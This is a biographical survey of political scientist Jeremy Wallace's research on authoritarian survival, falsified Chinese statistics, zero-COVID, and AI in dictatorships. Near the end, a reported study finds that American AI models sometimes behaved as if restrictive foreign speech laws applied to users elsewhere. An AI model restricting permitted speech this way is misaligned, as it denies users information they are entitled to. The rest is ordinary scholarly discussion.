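# Jeremy Wallace: career and work of a scholar of Chinese politics

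## Education, first post and the book on cities, to 2015

Jeremy L. Wallace is an American political scientist who studies how China's rulers stay in power and how much they learn about the country they rule. He holds the A. Doak Barnett chair in China studies at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), where he started on July 1, 2024 (Johns Hopkins SAIS, *Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace, Renowned China Experts, to Join SAIS*, 2024). He is known mainly for two books, one about cities and one about official statistics, and for a 2022 essay about artificial intelligence and dictatorship.

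Wallace took a BA in economics and political science at Indiana University Bloomington and a PhD in political science at Stanford, according to the page *Jeremy Lee Wallace* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites the SAIS announcement. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014) lists the same two universities. His dissertation chapter *Cities and Stability*, in draft around 2007, draws on fieldwork in Chinese counties between 2005 and 2007. In it he thanks the political scientists Jean Oi and James Fearon. He later gave his first book the same title. By then he was an assistant professor of political science at Ohio State University, where a seed grant for his project *China's management of urbanization* supported research on how migration rules varied among Chinese localities.

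All of this work is about regime survival, or why some dictatorships last for decades while others fall within a few years. Most dictatorships that fall give way to another dictatorship rather than a democracy, for example through a coup or a split among the leaders.

Dictators need to know where threats to their survival lie but have poor means of finding out, which Wallace calls the authoritarian information problem. Elected governments learn what citizens think and what officials are doing from elections, newspapers and open criticism, but dictators have closed those channels. Their citizens hide grievances because complaining is risky, and local officials send good news upward because their careers depend on it. Researchers had studied how legislatures and politburos help insiders monitor one another, but Wallace noted in *Articles & Chapters* that they had paid much less attention to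 how the center learns about society and its own local agents.

### The Faustian bargain

*Cities, Redistribution, and Authoritarian Regime Survival* (2013) set out the general argument that Wallace's book applied to China a year later. The argument is that very large cities are more dangerous to governments, which fear large crowds whatever share of the city they represent. A protest of 100,000 people requires only the angriest 1 percent of residents in a city of ten million, but 10 percent in a city of one million. In over 90 percent of countries the largest city is also the capital, which puts the crowd within reach of the ruler's compound and in view of the army and the rest of the elite.

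Rulers know this, so they hold down food prices and subsidize housing in the cities at the countryside's expense. Political scientists call this urban bias. Rulers rarely tax farmers openly to support the cities. Instead, they restrict exports or manipulate the exchange rate, which leaves farmers with less for their crops. Small farmers are a good target because they live far apart and find it hard to organize, even where they are the majority.

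Economists had already connected urban bias with oversized capitals, and Wallace connected it with the fall of regimes. Subsidies in the capital and taxes on villages encourage farmers to move to the capital. The newcomers also need food, and they push down wages for residents who work outside the protected formal sector. The government then has to take more from the countryside to keep a bigger city quiet, which sends more people to the city. Wallace calls this a Faustian bargain because it keeps the city calm now but makes it more dangerous later. Rulers accept it because a riot over bread prices could bring them down this year, while an overgrown capital takes many years to become a threat.

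### The test across countries

Wallace assembled data on nondemocratic regimes from 1946 to 2004. He counted coups, uprisings and democratic transitions that brought in a new leader as the end of a regime, but not orderly successions in which the same party stayed in charge, such as Jiang Zemin's handover to Hu Jintao in China. This rule reduced the number of regimes from 792 to 436.

Wallace's main variable is urban concentration, the capital's share of a country's urban population, which he takes from United Nations estimates. This differs from urbanization, the share of the whole population that lives in cities. In the 2007 draft, Wallace reported that urbanization made collapse more likely. The published article's appendix shows no link between urbanization and collapse, and Wallace now argues that the danger comes from having one dominant city. This substantial change helps the theory,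 since rich and stable dictatorships can be highly urban.

Regimes with above-average urban concentration lasted an average of 8.6 years and collapsed at a rate of 9.2 percent a year. The others lasted 12.4 years and collapsed at a rate of 5.6 percent. To allow for other causes, Wallace used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the risk that a surviving regime will collapse at a given moment. The model is h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx), where h₀ is the baseline risk, x the factor and β its estimated weight. For urban concentration, β was 0.981 with controls for regime type and the presence of a legislature. Adding income per head changed it only slightly, to 0.987. Moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above, a gap of roughly 39 percentage points in the capital's share, raises the risk of collapse by 47 percent.

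Wallace tested whether dominant capitals were simply a sign of weak states that provide nothing outside the capital. He found almost no correlation between concentration and income per head, his stand-in for state capacity. He also replaced the capital's share with its absolute population, which does not depend on how many other cities a country has. The same two-standard-deviation increase then raised the risk by 63 percent overall and by 112 percent in countries of more than ten million people, so tiny states do not account for the whole result.

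The proposed mechanism also has some support. When the capital's share of the urban population goes from 20 to 40 percent, the estimated chance of at least one strike, riot or similar event in a year rises from 42 to 56 percent. The counts come from news reports, and reporters notice protests in capitals more than those elsewhere. Wallace answers that unobserved unrest probably matters less to a regime's survival. That is reasonable, but the true frequency of protest remains unknown.

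The evidence that concentration is dangerous holds up fairly well, but the evidence for the bargain is weaker. Wallace measured urban bias with World Bank estimates of how far government policy helps or hurts agriculture relative to other sectors, which covered only 35 nondemocratic countries. An increase of one standard deviation in urban bias was associated with about one additional percentage point of the urban population living in the capital, or 50,000 people in a country with five million city dwellers. In the model that includes both variables, that additional point of concentration raises the risk of collapse by about 2 percent. The increase in urban bias directly lowers the risk by something like a third, based on a standard deviation inferred from the published coefficients. On those figures, urban bias would leave a dictator safer overall.

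Wallace's claim that the long-run harm overwhelms the benefits relies on a further model, which controls for regime type. In that model, the direct benefit of urban bias shrinks and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the estimated harm from concentration falls by only about a tenth. He reads this as support for a Faustian bargain, but such a bargain requires a benefit, and with these controls the data no longer show one. The harm may compound over decades, but the estimated effect of urban bias on concentration is no larger after ten years than after one, only more precise.

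### China's way around it

For decades the People's Republic taxed farmers to build urban industry, but it did not end up with the few enormous cities ringed by slums that this theory predicts. In 2005 about 43 percent of its people lived in urban areas, compared with an average of over 50 percent in countries with similar incomes. In *Cities and Stability*, Wallace (2014) credits the hukou, China's household registration system, which ties access to public services to a registered place. He calls it a loophole in the bargain because it let the party favor city dwellers while keeping farmers out of the cities.

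The government set the system up in the 1950s and began using it seriously to restrict movement in 1960. Food rationing helped enforce it. Ration coupons were often valid only in the place that issued them, so a farmer who moved to a city without permission had trouble getting food there. People could still move freely from a large city to a smaller one, or to the countryside. Between 1964 and 1982 the urban share of the population rose only from 18.3 to 20.9 percent.

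Markets loosened this control in the 1980s, because anyone with money could buy food without a coupon. By 2005, official surveys counted more than 147 million people living away from their registered homes. But registration still mattered. In the draft chapter, Wallace describes a traffic accident in Chongqing in December 2005 that killed three girls. Two of the families received 200,000 yuan each, around $25,000. The third family, which had lived in the city for over ten years but still held a rural hukou, was offered 58,000 yuan.

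As the barrier weakened, Beijing turned to financial incentives. From about 2002 it cut and then abolished the agricultural tax, and began paying farmers subsidies for seed, fertilizer and machinery. Every county that Wallace visited between 2005 and 2007 had made the change. The government presented it as a fight against inequality. Wallace argues that it also served to slow migration. Farmers who received subsidies and could not sell their land had less reason to leave. He points to Wen Tiejun, a prominent scholar affiliated with the party, who tied rural subsidies and the delay in privatizing land to a fear of "Latin Americanization", meaning unequal megacities with slums and crime.

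If that is right, money from Beijing should go to restless provinces and to provinces that send out migrants. Checking this required a measure of unrest, but the official protest figures were inconsistent. Western newspapers were citing 74,000 protests in 2004 and 87,000 in 2005 as if they formed one rising series. Wallace traced them to two different police categories, one of which can include counterfeiting money and impersonating an officer. The ministry later published a third series, with only 30,700 incidents for 2005. So he built his own index from labor disputes, petitions to the government and registered unemployment. He had petition figures for only 16 provinces and imputed the rest statistically. Shanghai ranked as the least stable province, which he attributed partly to how easily its residents can reach a petition office.

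He then compared 30 provinces from 1999 to 2004. A province with instability one standard deviation higher received about 34.5 yuan more per person in discretionary transfers, against an average of 340, and the link held when he compared each province only with itself over time. Provinces that exported workers also received more. This second result is the more important one for the theory, because unrest might attract money for many reasons, but it is also the weaker of the two. Wallace concedes in a footnote that adding either urbanization or income alone to the basic model weakens the migration effect and can reverse it. Transfers to provincial governments are also not evidence that any farmer received the money and stayed home.

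The financial crisis of 2008–09 was a harder test of the argument. Export orders collapsed, and tens of millions of migrant workers left the coastal cities. Without the hukou, many of them might have stayed in the big cities, jobless. In Wallace's account, they scattered across the villages, counties and smaller cities of the interior, where angry people are far apart. The government also provided loans in the cities for immediate relief and long-term infrastructure spending aimed at the interior. The episode fits the theory well, but it is only one case, and because the dispersal and the stimulus happened together, nobody can say how much the hukou contributed to the calm.

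Wallace also seems to accept that a city's size is not all that matters. Ian Johnson of the New York Times asked him in an interview, excerpted by the China Speakers Bureau, whether Beijing's rapid growth endangered the government. Wallace replied that the city was for the most part "full of winners" from the economic reforms, who were likely to support the regime, and that its migrants had done less well. The makeup of the capital's population therefore matters as well as its size, but a measure based on population share cannot account for makeup.

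### Protest as a source of information

The dissertation chapter contains an early version of the question that later dominated Wallace's research. Wallace observed that most protests in China target local officials or businesses and appeal to Beijing for help, which makes them useful to Beijing. Under the Letters and Visits system (xinfang), citizens bring complaints to government offices, and superiors punish local officials who attract too many. Street protest works similarly, although it is illegal.

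His main example is a land dispute in Dingzhou, in Hebei province. Villagers had occupied land that a power plant wanted for storing coal ash. In June 2005, two to three hundred men in helmets and combat fatigues attacked them with guns and homemade pikes, killing six. The survivors told reporters that they trusted the party center but not the local police. Within days the city's party secretary had lost his post, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. Wallace calls both the violence and the punishment rare. The case also shows how late such information can arrive, since Beijing stepped in after people had died. An official who expects to be punished for complaints can also protect himself by silencing the people who complain.

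Wallace preferred census data on migration to other population figures partly because superiors do not use the census to judge officials, so nobody has much reason to falsify it. While still at Ohio State, he also examined whether officials falsified GDP, the figure they cared about most. By December 2014, when he presented his book on cities in New York, he was studying how the regime gathers information and how that related to its anti-corruption campaign, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He left Ohio State in 2015, and by July ChinaFile listed him as an associate professor of government at Cornell.

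## Cornell and the study of China's rule by numbers, 2014 to 2023

Wallace taught in Cornell's Department of Government from 2015 to 2024. *Book Event* (2022), an announcement by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists him as an associate professor in November 2022, and he was a full professor by 2023. The Wilson Center's fellowship profile, *Jeremy Wallace*, records that he also directed Cornell's East Asia Program. From 2016 to 2019 he led a project called "China's Cities: Divisions and Plans", with $149,993 from Cornell's Institute for the Social Sciences. His team was Panle Barwick, Shanjun Li, Eli Friedman and Jessica Chen Weiss, whose CV the U.S. Congress (2019) published. He spent 2021–22 on leave at Georgetown.

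Wallace mainly studied official statistics in these years. This work grew out of the question he had taken up at Ohio State, whether Chinese officials falsify GDP figures.

### Do provinces inflate their growth?

Wallace's article "Juking the Stats?" appeared online in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2014 and in print in January 2016. The title uses a phrase from the television series *The Wire* for changing a reported number instead of the thing it measures. In the series, police commanders make crime appear lower by recording robberies as larcenies.

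The method comes from Li Keqiang, who ran the northeastern province of Liaoning in 2007 and later became premier. That year he told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". To judge Liaoning's economy, he looked at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. He said with a smile that all other figures were "for reference only". WikiLeaks later released the embassy's cable about the conversation.

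Wallace saw two reasons to falsify statistics. A national government may want to hide a slump, because people are more likely to act against the government if they know that others are suffering too. Local officials may want promotions, and their superiors judge them partly by GDP figures that their own subordinates calculate. Either will lie if the expected gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and that chance is smaller in a country without elections or a free press. Wallace therefore expected falsification in the most politically sensitive numbers at the most sensitive times.

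The financial crisis of 2008 looked like one such moment. At the start of 2009, China's electricity production was 10 percent lower than a year earlier, but official GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. Wallace thought it hasty to infer fraud from one episode, so he looked for the same pattern across many cases in the provinces.

For each province and period he calculated

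gap = GDP growth − electricity growth.

GDP and electricity figures normally move together, but electricity figures attract little political attention. Wallace compared the gap between the two in years when a province changed its party secretary or governor with the gap in other years. If officials pad GDP when their careers are at stake, the gap should widen in years of turnover.

In the annual data, which cover 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, the gap was about 0.9 to 1 percentage point larger in turnover years. Tibet was left out because it had no figures for electricity consumption. The result barely changed when Wallace controlled for industrial growth, income per head, the size of the service sector, and fixed differences between provinces and between years. For the quarterly data, from 2001 to 2008, he had to use electricity production instead of consumption. Because provinces trade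 power with one another, he also controlled for their net exports of electricity. In these data, the increase ranged from slightly over 1 point to slightly over 1.5.

In an invented province with an economy of 1,000 billion yuan, output really grows by 10 percent a year and electricity use by 12 percent. If the province reports honestly, the gap between reported growth and electricity growth is −2 percentage points. In the year its governor leaves, the province reports growth of 11 percent, so the gap becomes −1 and reported output is 1,110 billion yuan instead of 1,100 billion. Real output the next year is 1,210 billion. If the new governor reports that figure honestly, growth is only 9 percent, because the previous year's figure was too high, and the gap drops to −3. Wallace found a similar swing in the real data, where the average gap was −0.48 in turnover years and −2.94 in the years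 after them.

The main rival explanation is a real political business cycle. A governor who expects to move may push through spending that actually raises output, and if the money goes into services or construction, GDP can rise without much extra electricity. Wallace controlled for the service sector's share of the economy and, separately, for construction growth, and the turnover effect remained in both tests. The construction test is more convincing, because a sector's share of the economy changes slowly, and a one-year burst of spending on services could raise GDP while barely changing that share.

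Wallace argues that even if all Chinese statistics were invented, as a more radical skeptic might say, that would not explain why the numbers follow the timing of officials' careers.

The article's turnover variable counts promotions, sideways moves and dismissals alike, so it cannot show whether officials who padded their figures did better. No one knows whether Beijing was fooled, either. Wallace suggests that a padded figure might even signal that an official understands how the system works.

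Wallace nonetheless called China's development "fundamentally real" in a December 2022 podcast interview, The China Project's *How the Chinese Communist Party controls data*. He described the typical lie as reporting growth of 11 percent instead of 10. Nobody would believe a claim of 300 percent, so officials try to report slightly higher growth than their rivals.

The test assumes that local leaders control the people who calculate their GDP. In a December 2015 post on the political science site Good Authority, Wallace noted that the Chinese government had just admitted, in Chinese as well as English, that its statistics were not always reliable. Later reforms weakened local leaders' control over the numbers. In Zhejiang, the provincial government took over the calculation of its cities' GDP. Firms began sending data directly to a national platform, and higher statistical agencies gained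 the power to discipline local statisticians. From 2018, various provinces and cities admitted missing their growth targets, which is hard to explain if they could still report any figure they liked. Wallace's data end in 2009, so the reforms don't affect his finding, but the same padding may not continue today.

### Officials with friends above

In their working paper *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, Jiang and Wallace (2017) moved from provinces to cities and asked who falsifies less. To estimate what each city's growth should have been, they used a random forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. They measured exaggeration by subtracting this "plausible growth rate" from the official rate. If the forest was trained on official growth figures, any exaggeration common to all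 cities would be included in its estimates, so the measure would be better for comparing cities than for finding the true size of the economy.

Over-reporting was less severe in cities whose superiors had strong informal networks. Jiang and Wallace explain this as substitution. A leader with personal contacts in a city has another way to learn what is happening there and depends less on the formal reports. In the 2022 interview, Wallace gave a somewhat different reason, which was that officials with a patron already have a good chance of promotion and so have less to gain from a risky lie.

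Patronage therefore has a use that a purely formal account of the Chinese state would leave out. Wallace does not recommend replacing numbers with patronage, because a system run only on personal ties would also be unstable.

### Why the party chose a few numbers

Wallace made the provincial study part of a larger argument in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, which Oxford University Press published in November 2022. He asks how a revolutionary Communist party came to justify itself through GDP statistics, and why it then began to move away from them. The title echoes "seek truth from facts," an old Chinese expression that Mao Zedong used in 1938. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping revived it against Maoism to argue that results should guide policy.

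According to the University of Notre Dame's *Lecture by Jeremy Wallace* (2021), the party turned to numbers to survive the disasters of Mao's ideological rule. Deng brought back officials whom Mao had purged. They disagreed about methods but shared the goal of economic development, and growth gave them a record they could point to. The focus on growth also let Beijing supervise with little effort. It watched a few figures, above all GDP and tax revenue, and let local governments decide how to raise them. Bold officials could try markets while cautious ones waited to see what happened. Because Beijing did not look closely at local methods, the leadership also avoided objections from old revolutionaries who would have opposed capitalism if they had seen it up close. Wallace calls this arrangement limited, quantified vision.

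During Mao's Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1962, local officials reported impossibly large harvests. The central government based its usual share of the grain on these reports, and some thirty million people died in the famine. Wallace thinks the memory of this disaster limited later lying, which would help explain why officials padded growth figures by a percentage point and not by a factor of ten.

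The system worked through the cadre evaluation system, the yearly scoring of local officials. The forms are mostly secret, but some leak out or appear in yearbooks by accident, and Wallace and his research assistants collected about 35 of them. The Oxford political scientist Patricia Thornton (2023), in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, a review that shares the book's title, describes a 1998 scheme with 18 indicators of three kinds:

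- Veto targets, such as social stability, could block a promotion however good the rest of the score was.
- Hard targets were mostly economic, such as income, industrial production and tax revenue.
- Soft targets included environmental protection and party building.

Wallace gave The China Project typical weights for evaluating officials, out of 100 points: 15 for economic development, 10 for tax revenue and 3 for the environment. Losing a fifth of the development points lowered an official's score as much as losing all the environment points. This gave officials a reason to keep a polluting factory open if closing it would slow development.

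Targets of this kind often changed real conduct as well as reports. Beijing set provinces a ceiling for industrial accidents, and accidents fell. But a chart of the reported totals shows many provinces just below the ceiling and almost none just above it, an unlikely pattern for real accidents. Targets could also do great harm when officials met them honestly. In *Seeking Truth & Hiding Facts*, a review for *Pacific Affairs*, Kerry Ratigan connects local quotas with the brutal enforcement of the one-child policy, though Ratigan wrongly dates that policy to the Mao era. Ratigan would like more research on numbers as tools of coercion, such as the targets given to police in Xinjiang for finding alleged separatists.

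### Smog and green GDP

According to Thornton's account of the book, China's economy grew sixteenfold between 1978 and 2008. Pollution, debt and corruption grew too, but officials had little reason to care because of how they were evaluated. In 2007 Premier Wen Jiabao called the economy "unstable, unbalanced, uncoordinated and unsustainable". His government added more indicators to the evaluations, but growth and revenue still counted most.

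Air pollution is Wallace's best example, because China tried two ways of counting it. Green GDP, an attempt to subtract environmental damage from economic output, failed. It required officials to agree on a price for dirty air and water, and it would have lowered the figure their careers depended on.

PM2.5 is a much simpler measure, the concentration of particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. The US embassy in Beijing put a monitor on its grounds and published the readings. In November 2010 the reading went off the scale and the embassy described the air on its feed as "crazy bad", which caused a minor diplomatic incident. In October 2011 the embassy reported air "beyond index" on a day when the city called it "slightly polluted". The city was measuring particles of a different size and had moved monitoring stations toward the cleaner suburbs, so it had not necessarily invented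 its figure.

Residents could check PM2.5 readings by looking out of the window, which they could not do with green GDP, and the readings came from a source that local officials did not control. After severe smog, Wen's government promised to monitor PM2.5. Wallace says that the air was much better by 2018 and 2019, though he also mentions falsified counts of "blue sky days". The government had addressed one blind spot by adding another number, but as Ratigan points out, PM2.5 covers only one part of China's environmental problems.

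### Was Beijing blind on purpose?

Wallace writes that Beijing "intentionally limited its vision into localities" and could see more whenever it chose. Thornton finds it unclear what evidence supports this. Perhaps the state was too poor in the Deng years to watch its local agents, and watched them more closely once growth had given it the money. In that case, closer supervision would probably have come with wealth under any leader, whereas if Beijing chose not to look, a leader could change the system by deciding to.

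Wallace had held his view since at least 2015, when he wrote in a post on Good Authority that the center limited its oversight to give local officials a free hand. Some of his evidence supports it. Superiors were aware of the environment, since they listed it on a score sheet, but they gave it only three points. Li Keqiang knew which figures to distrust and which to use instead. Beijing also obtained information about PM2.5 once it decided that it wanted it.

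But these examples come from 1998 or later, when the state was already much richer, so they are weak evidence about the years just after Mao, when the system took shape. "Juking the Stats?" itself describes monitoring as so expensive that the center could hardly know local conditions with certainty. Even a government that wants information may not get it. China built a system for reporting new diseases after the SARS epidemic, but according to Wallace, the authorities in Wuhan still blocked news of COVID-19 from reaching Beijing, partly to protect local party congresses.

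Deliberate choice explains the weights on the score sheets of the 2000s well, but it is still a hypothesis about how the system began. Records showing that leaders around 1980 rejected closer supervision when they had the resources for it would do a lot to confirm that hypothesis.

### Xi's neopolitical turn

Economic growth, which the party had used to justify its rule, was slowing by the time Xi Jinping took over in 2012, just as problems it had not measured became impossible to ignore. In 2013 Xi told officials in Hunan not to make heroes of people for GDP growth alone. That year a provincial party secretary confessed on television to having cared too much about the size of the economy and the speed of development. The scene struck Wallace because party secretaries had been expected to pursue those goals for decades.

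Wallace uses the term "neopolitical turn" for the change that followed. Xi launched a huge anti-corruption campaign, which also let central leaders see much more of what local governments were doing. He concentrated decision-making in the center and in his own hands, and brought party ideology back into public life. The Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, shrank from nine members to seven.

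Wallace interprets the turn as both an attempt to fix the economy and a hedge against failing to do so. If corrupt officials were holding the economy back, removing them might restore growth. If growth could not be restored, the party would need another reason to rule, such as clean government or national strength. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because it would fit either economic success or failure, and a leader who simply wanted more power might have done many of the same things. Wallace does guard against one kind of hindsight by arguing that Xi's course was not obvious in 2012 and 2013, when the leadership was still debating which problems mattered most and an early campaign against inequality was also possible.

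The retreat from numbers has been partial at best. After missing its growth target in 2022, the government announced a target of 5 percent for 2023. *Common Prosperity*, Wallace's 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, described Xi's talk of sharing wealth as more slogan than policy and pointed to the return of old habits. In the first quarter of 2023, state investment rose by 10 percent and private investment by 0.6 percent. *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, Yan's (2023) review for *The China Quarterly*, likewise regards rule by numbers as far from obsolete. Yan also questions how distinctively Chinese the practice is, since states around the world took up statistics after the Second World War to make sense of their societies. Wallace's account of why the party relied so heavily on so few figures could still hold, but a comparison with other countries would help to show what was special about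 China's case.

### One number again

Wallace was finishing the book when COVID-19 broke out, and he wrote about the pandemic's statistics from the start. In Good Authority's *China is reporting big successes in the coronavirus fight*, he doubted the early Chinese figures mainly because local and national authorities had suppressed the first reports. Xi reportedly began a national response on January 7, 2020, but said nothing in public until January 20. Wallace and Weiss (2020) made a similar criticism of the United States in an April opinion piece for the *Los Angeles Times*, accusing the Trump administration of worrying more about managing "the numbers" than about Americans' health.

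Zero-COVID, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak, gave officials their clearest target. For a long time it worked. By May 2022, after the lockdown of Shanghai, Wallace was calling it a catastrophic success and comparing it with the pursuit of GDP in a Bangor Daily News essay, *The catastrophic success of China's zero-COVID policy* (2022). Officials had more reason to care about their superiors than about the people under lockdown. To keep cases at zero, they separated children from their parents and withheld medical care, and the official death rate was suspiciously low.

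Xi had tied the zero-COVID policy to himself, so when protests broke out in November 2022, some crowds called for him to step down. Wallace saw this as a drawback of personal rule. Under the old system people could blame a local official, but they blamed Xi because they had heard for three years that the policy was his.

China dropped zero-COVID in December. Wallace told The China Project on December 13 that he had expected officials to distort the truth somewhat, as they did with GDP, and was surprised to see what looked like flat denial. Official infections were falling because testing had collapsed, while everyone he spoke to with family or friends in Beijing described people who were sick or hiding from the virus. Wallace said that Xi was not Mao, but that the denial made him worry he had underestimated Xi's belief in the power to shape reality.

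He also suggested that perhaps even the end of zero-COVID was really about GDP. Markets had fallen after the party congress in October, and there were stories of rich families moving money to Singapore. The protests and the economic trouble came within weeks of each other, so the timing does not establish which mattered more.

At Cornell, Wallace also wrote about subjects other than Chinese statistics. In 2021 he published an article with Michael Neblo on COVID-19 in the *American Political Science Review* and one with Weiss on China's relationship with the international order in *International Organization*.

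## The 2022 essay with Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on AI and dictatorship

In 2022 Wallace applied his ideas about bad statistics to artificial intelligence in an essay with Henry Farrell of Johns Hopkins and Abraham Newman of Georgetown, two political scientists who often work together on economic security. Wallace had spent his 2021–22 leave at Georgetown's Mortara Center for International Studies. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) came out in the centennial issue of *Foreign Affairs*, and the magazine later chose it as one of its best of the year.

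Farrell, Newman and Wallace asked how machine learning affects a government's ability to notice its own mistakes. Most commentators at the time were asking whether the United States or China would win a race for AI. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee had called data the new oil and China the new OPEC, since a country with over a billion people and few limits on surveillance would have plenty of data.

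### Two kinds of feedback loop

A machine-learning system makes a prediction, scores the result against a goal its designers have set, and adjusts. YouTube's system predicts which video will keep a viewer watching, then checks the prediction against what the viewer does. This works less well when the system's earlier output, or people's prejudice, has shaped the data. Amazon once trained a recruiting tool on résumés that recruiters had rated, and the tool discriminated against women because the recruiters had.

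Governments also act, look at the result and adjust. Even in a democracy they may misread the result, because voters blame politicians for things outside their control and opposition parties exaggerate. But people treated unfairly by a hiring program can complain in public or seek redress, sometimes successfully. Autocrats make do with petitions, secret opinion surveys and statistics. Machine learning looks very attractive to them because it seems to show public opinion without the risks of open debate.

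Farrell and colleagues think this is a trap. The ruler's ideology influences what the state uses the software for, what goal it is given and how officials interpret the output. A ruler who believes that some minority is disloyal will have the software search for disloyalty among its members. Because the results are data, they look more objective than an adviser's opinion, and the ruler takes them as confirmation.

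Their clearest example is software that learns from arrest records to identify dissidents. Suppose two districts each contain 100 dissidents, but the police distrust the first district and made 60 of their last 100 arrests there. The software will rate the first district as more dangerous. If the police divide their patrols by that rating, and arrests depend on patrols, 60 percent of the new arrests will again come from the first district, and the new data will seem to confirm the rating. If the police instead send every patrol to the first district, all of the arrests will come from there, even though the two districts are still equally disloyal.

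The sociologist Ruha Benjamin had described a similar loop in ordinary policing, where residents and reporters can at least challenge it. In a dictatorship, people who challenge it may be arrested and added to the records themselves. The loop should also be worse for dissent than for most crimes, because the police largely decide who counts as a dissident, whereas victims report burglaries wherever they happen.

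A second example in the essay, software that finds and deletes complaints on social media, is less convincing. China used to leave many complaints online, possibly because the leadership learned from them. *Spirals of Delusion* warns that automatic deletion would make policy mistakes harder to see. But a government can delete a post and keep a copy. It loses the information only if people stop writing such posts or officials hide deleted posts from their superiors.

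### The reply to Harari

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, recalled, speaking only for himself, that he had written the essay out of annoyance with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In 2018 Harari had argued that "the desire to concentrate all information and power in one place", which had handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, could become their great advantage in the twenty-first. In his account, they would collect data on everyone and use machine learning to work out what people wanted and how to manipulate them.

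Farrell, Newman and Wallace answer first that collecting all information in one place is of little use if much of it is false. They also argue that nobody has good evidence that algorithms can control minds on a mass scale. Advertisers with enormous budgets struggle to make people choose one product over a nearly identical one, and political beliefs are probably much harder to shift. Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that supposedly won the 2016 American election for Donald Trump with a secret technique, seems to have relied on standard personality surveys.

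The second answer has held up less well than the first. The essay appeared three months before ChatGPT. Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026) that there was now a lot of evidence that AI is very persuasive, perhaps more so than human writers. In the same interview, Jennifer Pan of Stanford doubted that effects found in experiments would hold in a real election, where many sources compete for attention. General-purpose models have also made the essay's remark that AI has trouble applying lessons from one field to another out of date. The argument about bad data doesn't depend on either point, because a more capable model still has to learn about a country from what its people dare to write and its officials choose to report.

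Wallace, Farrell and Newman foresaw the flood of generated text. Contractors for telecom companies had already sent the US Federal Communications Commission fake comments against net neutrality, which were easy to spot because tens of thousands were almost identical. A language model could write 20,000 different comments in the style of swing voters. A dictatorship that fills its own public debate with such text may divide its opponents, but it will also find it harder to tell what anyone believes.

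### Rules, a race or sabotage

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that the West should not welcome dictators' self-deception, because its victims would include the people who live under them and because a deluded government may start a war. They also reject deliberate sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's administrative data or planting misinformation on its social media, because the two sides' information systems are connected and false data could spread back to the West.

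Later research supports the essay's claim that authoritarian control of information can affect AI in democracies. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, pointed out that censored text and propaganda can influence AI built in democracies. Waight and Yang (2026), writing with several colleagues in *Nature*, found that state control of the media affects the output of American models. Good Authority, where Wallace is an editor, published a summary of the study. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave ten commercial models identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws. Fortune (2026) reported that American models sometimes behaved as if those restrictions also applied to users elsewhere.

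Farrell, Newman and Wallace recommend shared international rules instead of a race or sabotage. They find hope in disagreement inside the Chinese state, where some agencies want no limits on the government and others seem to recognize that AI endangers the government too. This is the weakest part of their argument. By their own account, a ruler caught in a loop cannot see it, and so has little reason to sign a treaty against it. Rules about AI also would not bring back the newspapers and elections that correct errors elsewhere.

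### What came from Wallace's research

The essay's view of dictatorship draws heavily on Wallace's earlier work. It takes the point that officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them from *Juking the Stats*, and it uses zero-COVID and the Chinese leadership's limited, quantified vision as examples.

The essay also discusses Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a victory for big data and AI. But some officials had moved people from their village homes into city apartments to improve the poverty figures, and some of those people became poor again. Xi later questioned whether "uniform quantitative targets" were the right approach.

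All this is good evidence that officials feed bad data into the system, but weaker evidence for a spiral, in which errors feed on themselves. In the poverty campaign no algorithm made the error grow, and Xi found out. The padding Wallace found in provincial GDP also stayed small, and nothing in his statistical work shows a spiral. Farrell acknowledged a year later that the essay's arguments were "plausibility claims" and said nobody should stake their life on them.

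Dictators can also lose touch with reality without software. The essay cites Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which seems to have rested on misjudging Ukrainian morale and Russia's own army. The working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a formal model of how this happens, in which repression makes the dictator safer for now but raises what he stands to lose later. He then picks subordinates for loyalty over competence, and their advice leads to worse decisions. If that is right, the question for *Spirals of Delusion* is how much machine learning adds to a process that was already under way.

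### Quieter streets

Critics of the essay's conclusion can point to evidence that AI strengthens repression. In *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025), Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations expects cheap language models to help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power longer. He describes the City Brain that the technology company Alibaba installed in Hangzhou in 2016. When a protest starts, the system can alert the police, show them where the nearest patrol cars are and suggest responses. Weber expects AI agents to go further, for instance by phoning activists to warn them off the next demonstration. He gives examples and forecasts but no measurements. His worry that busy police officers will click "confirm" on whatever the system proposes is close to one in the essay.

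Beraja, Kao and colleagues did measure the effect in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition software, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

It was harder to establish whether the software worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already acquired more AI. AI that other government agencies had bought made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from general wealth or modernity.

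The software firms also benefited. Two years after its first contract with police in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, many of them for commercial customers. The economists conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, though they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

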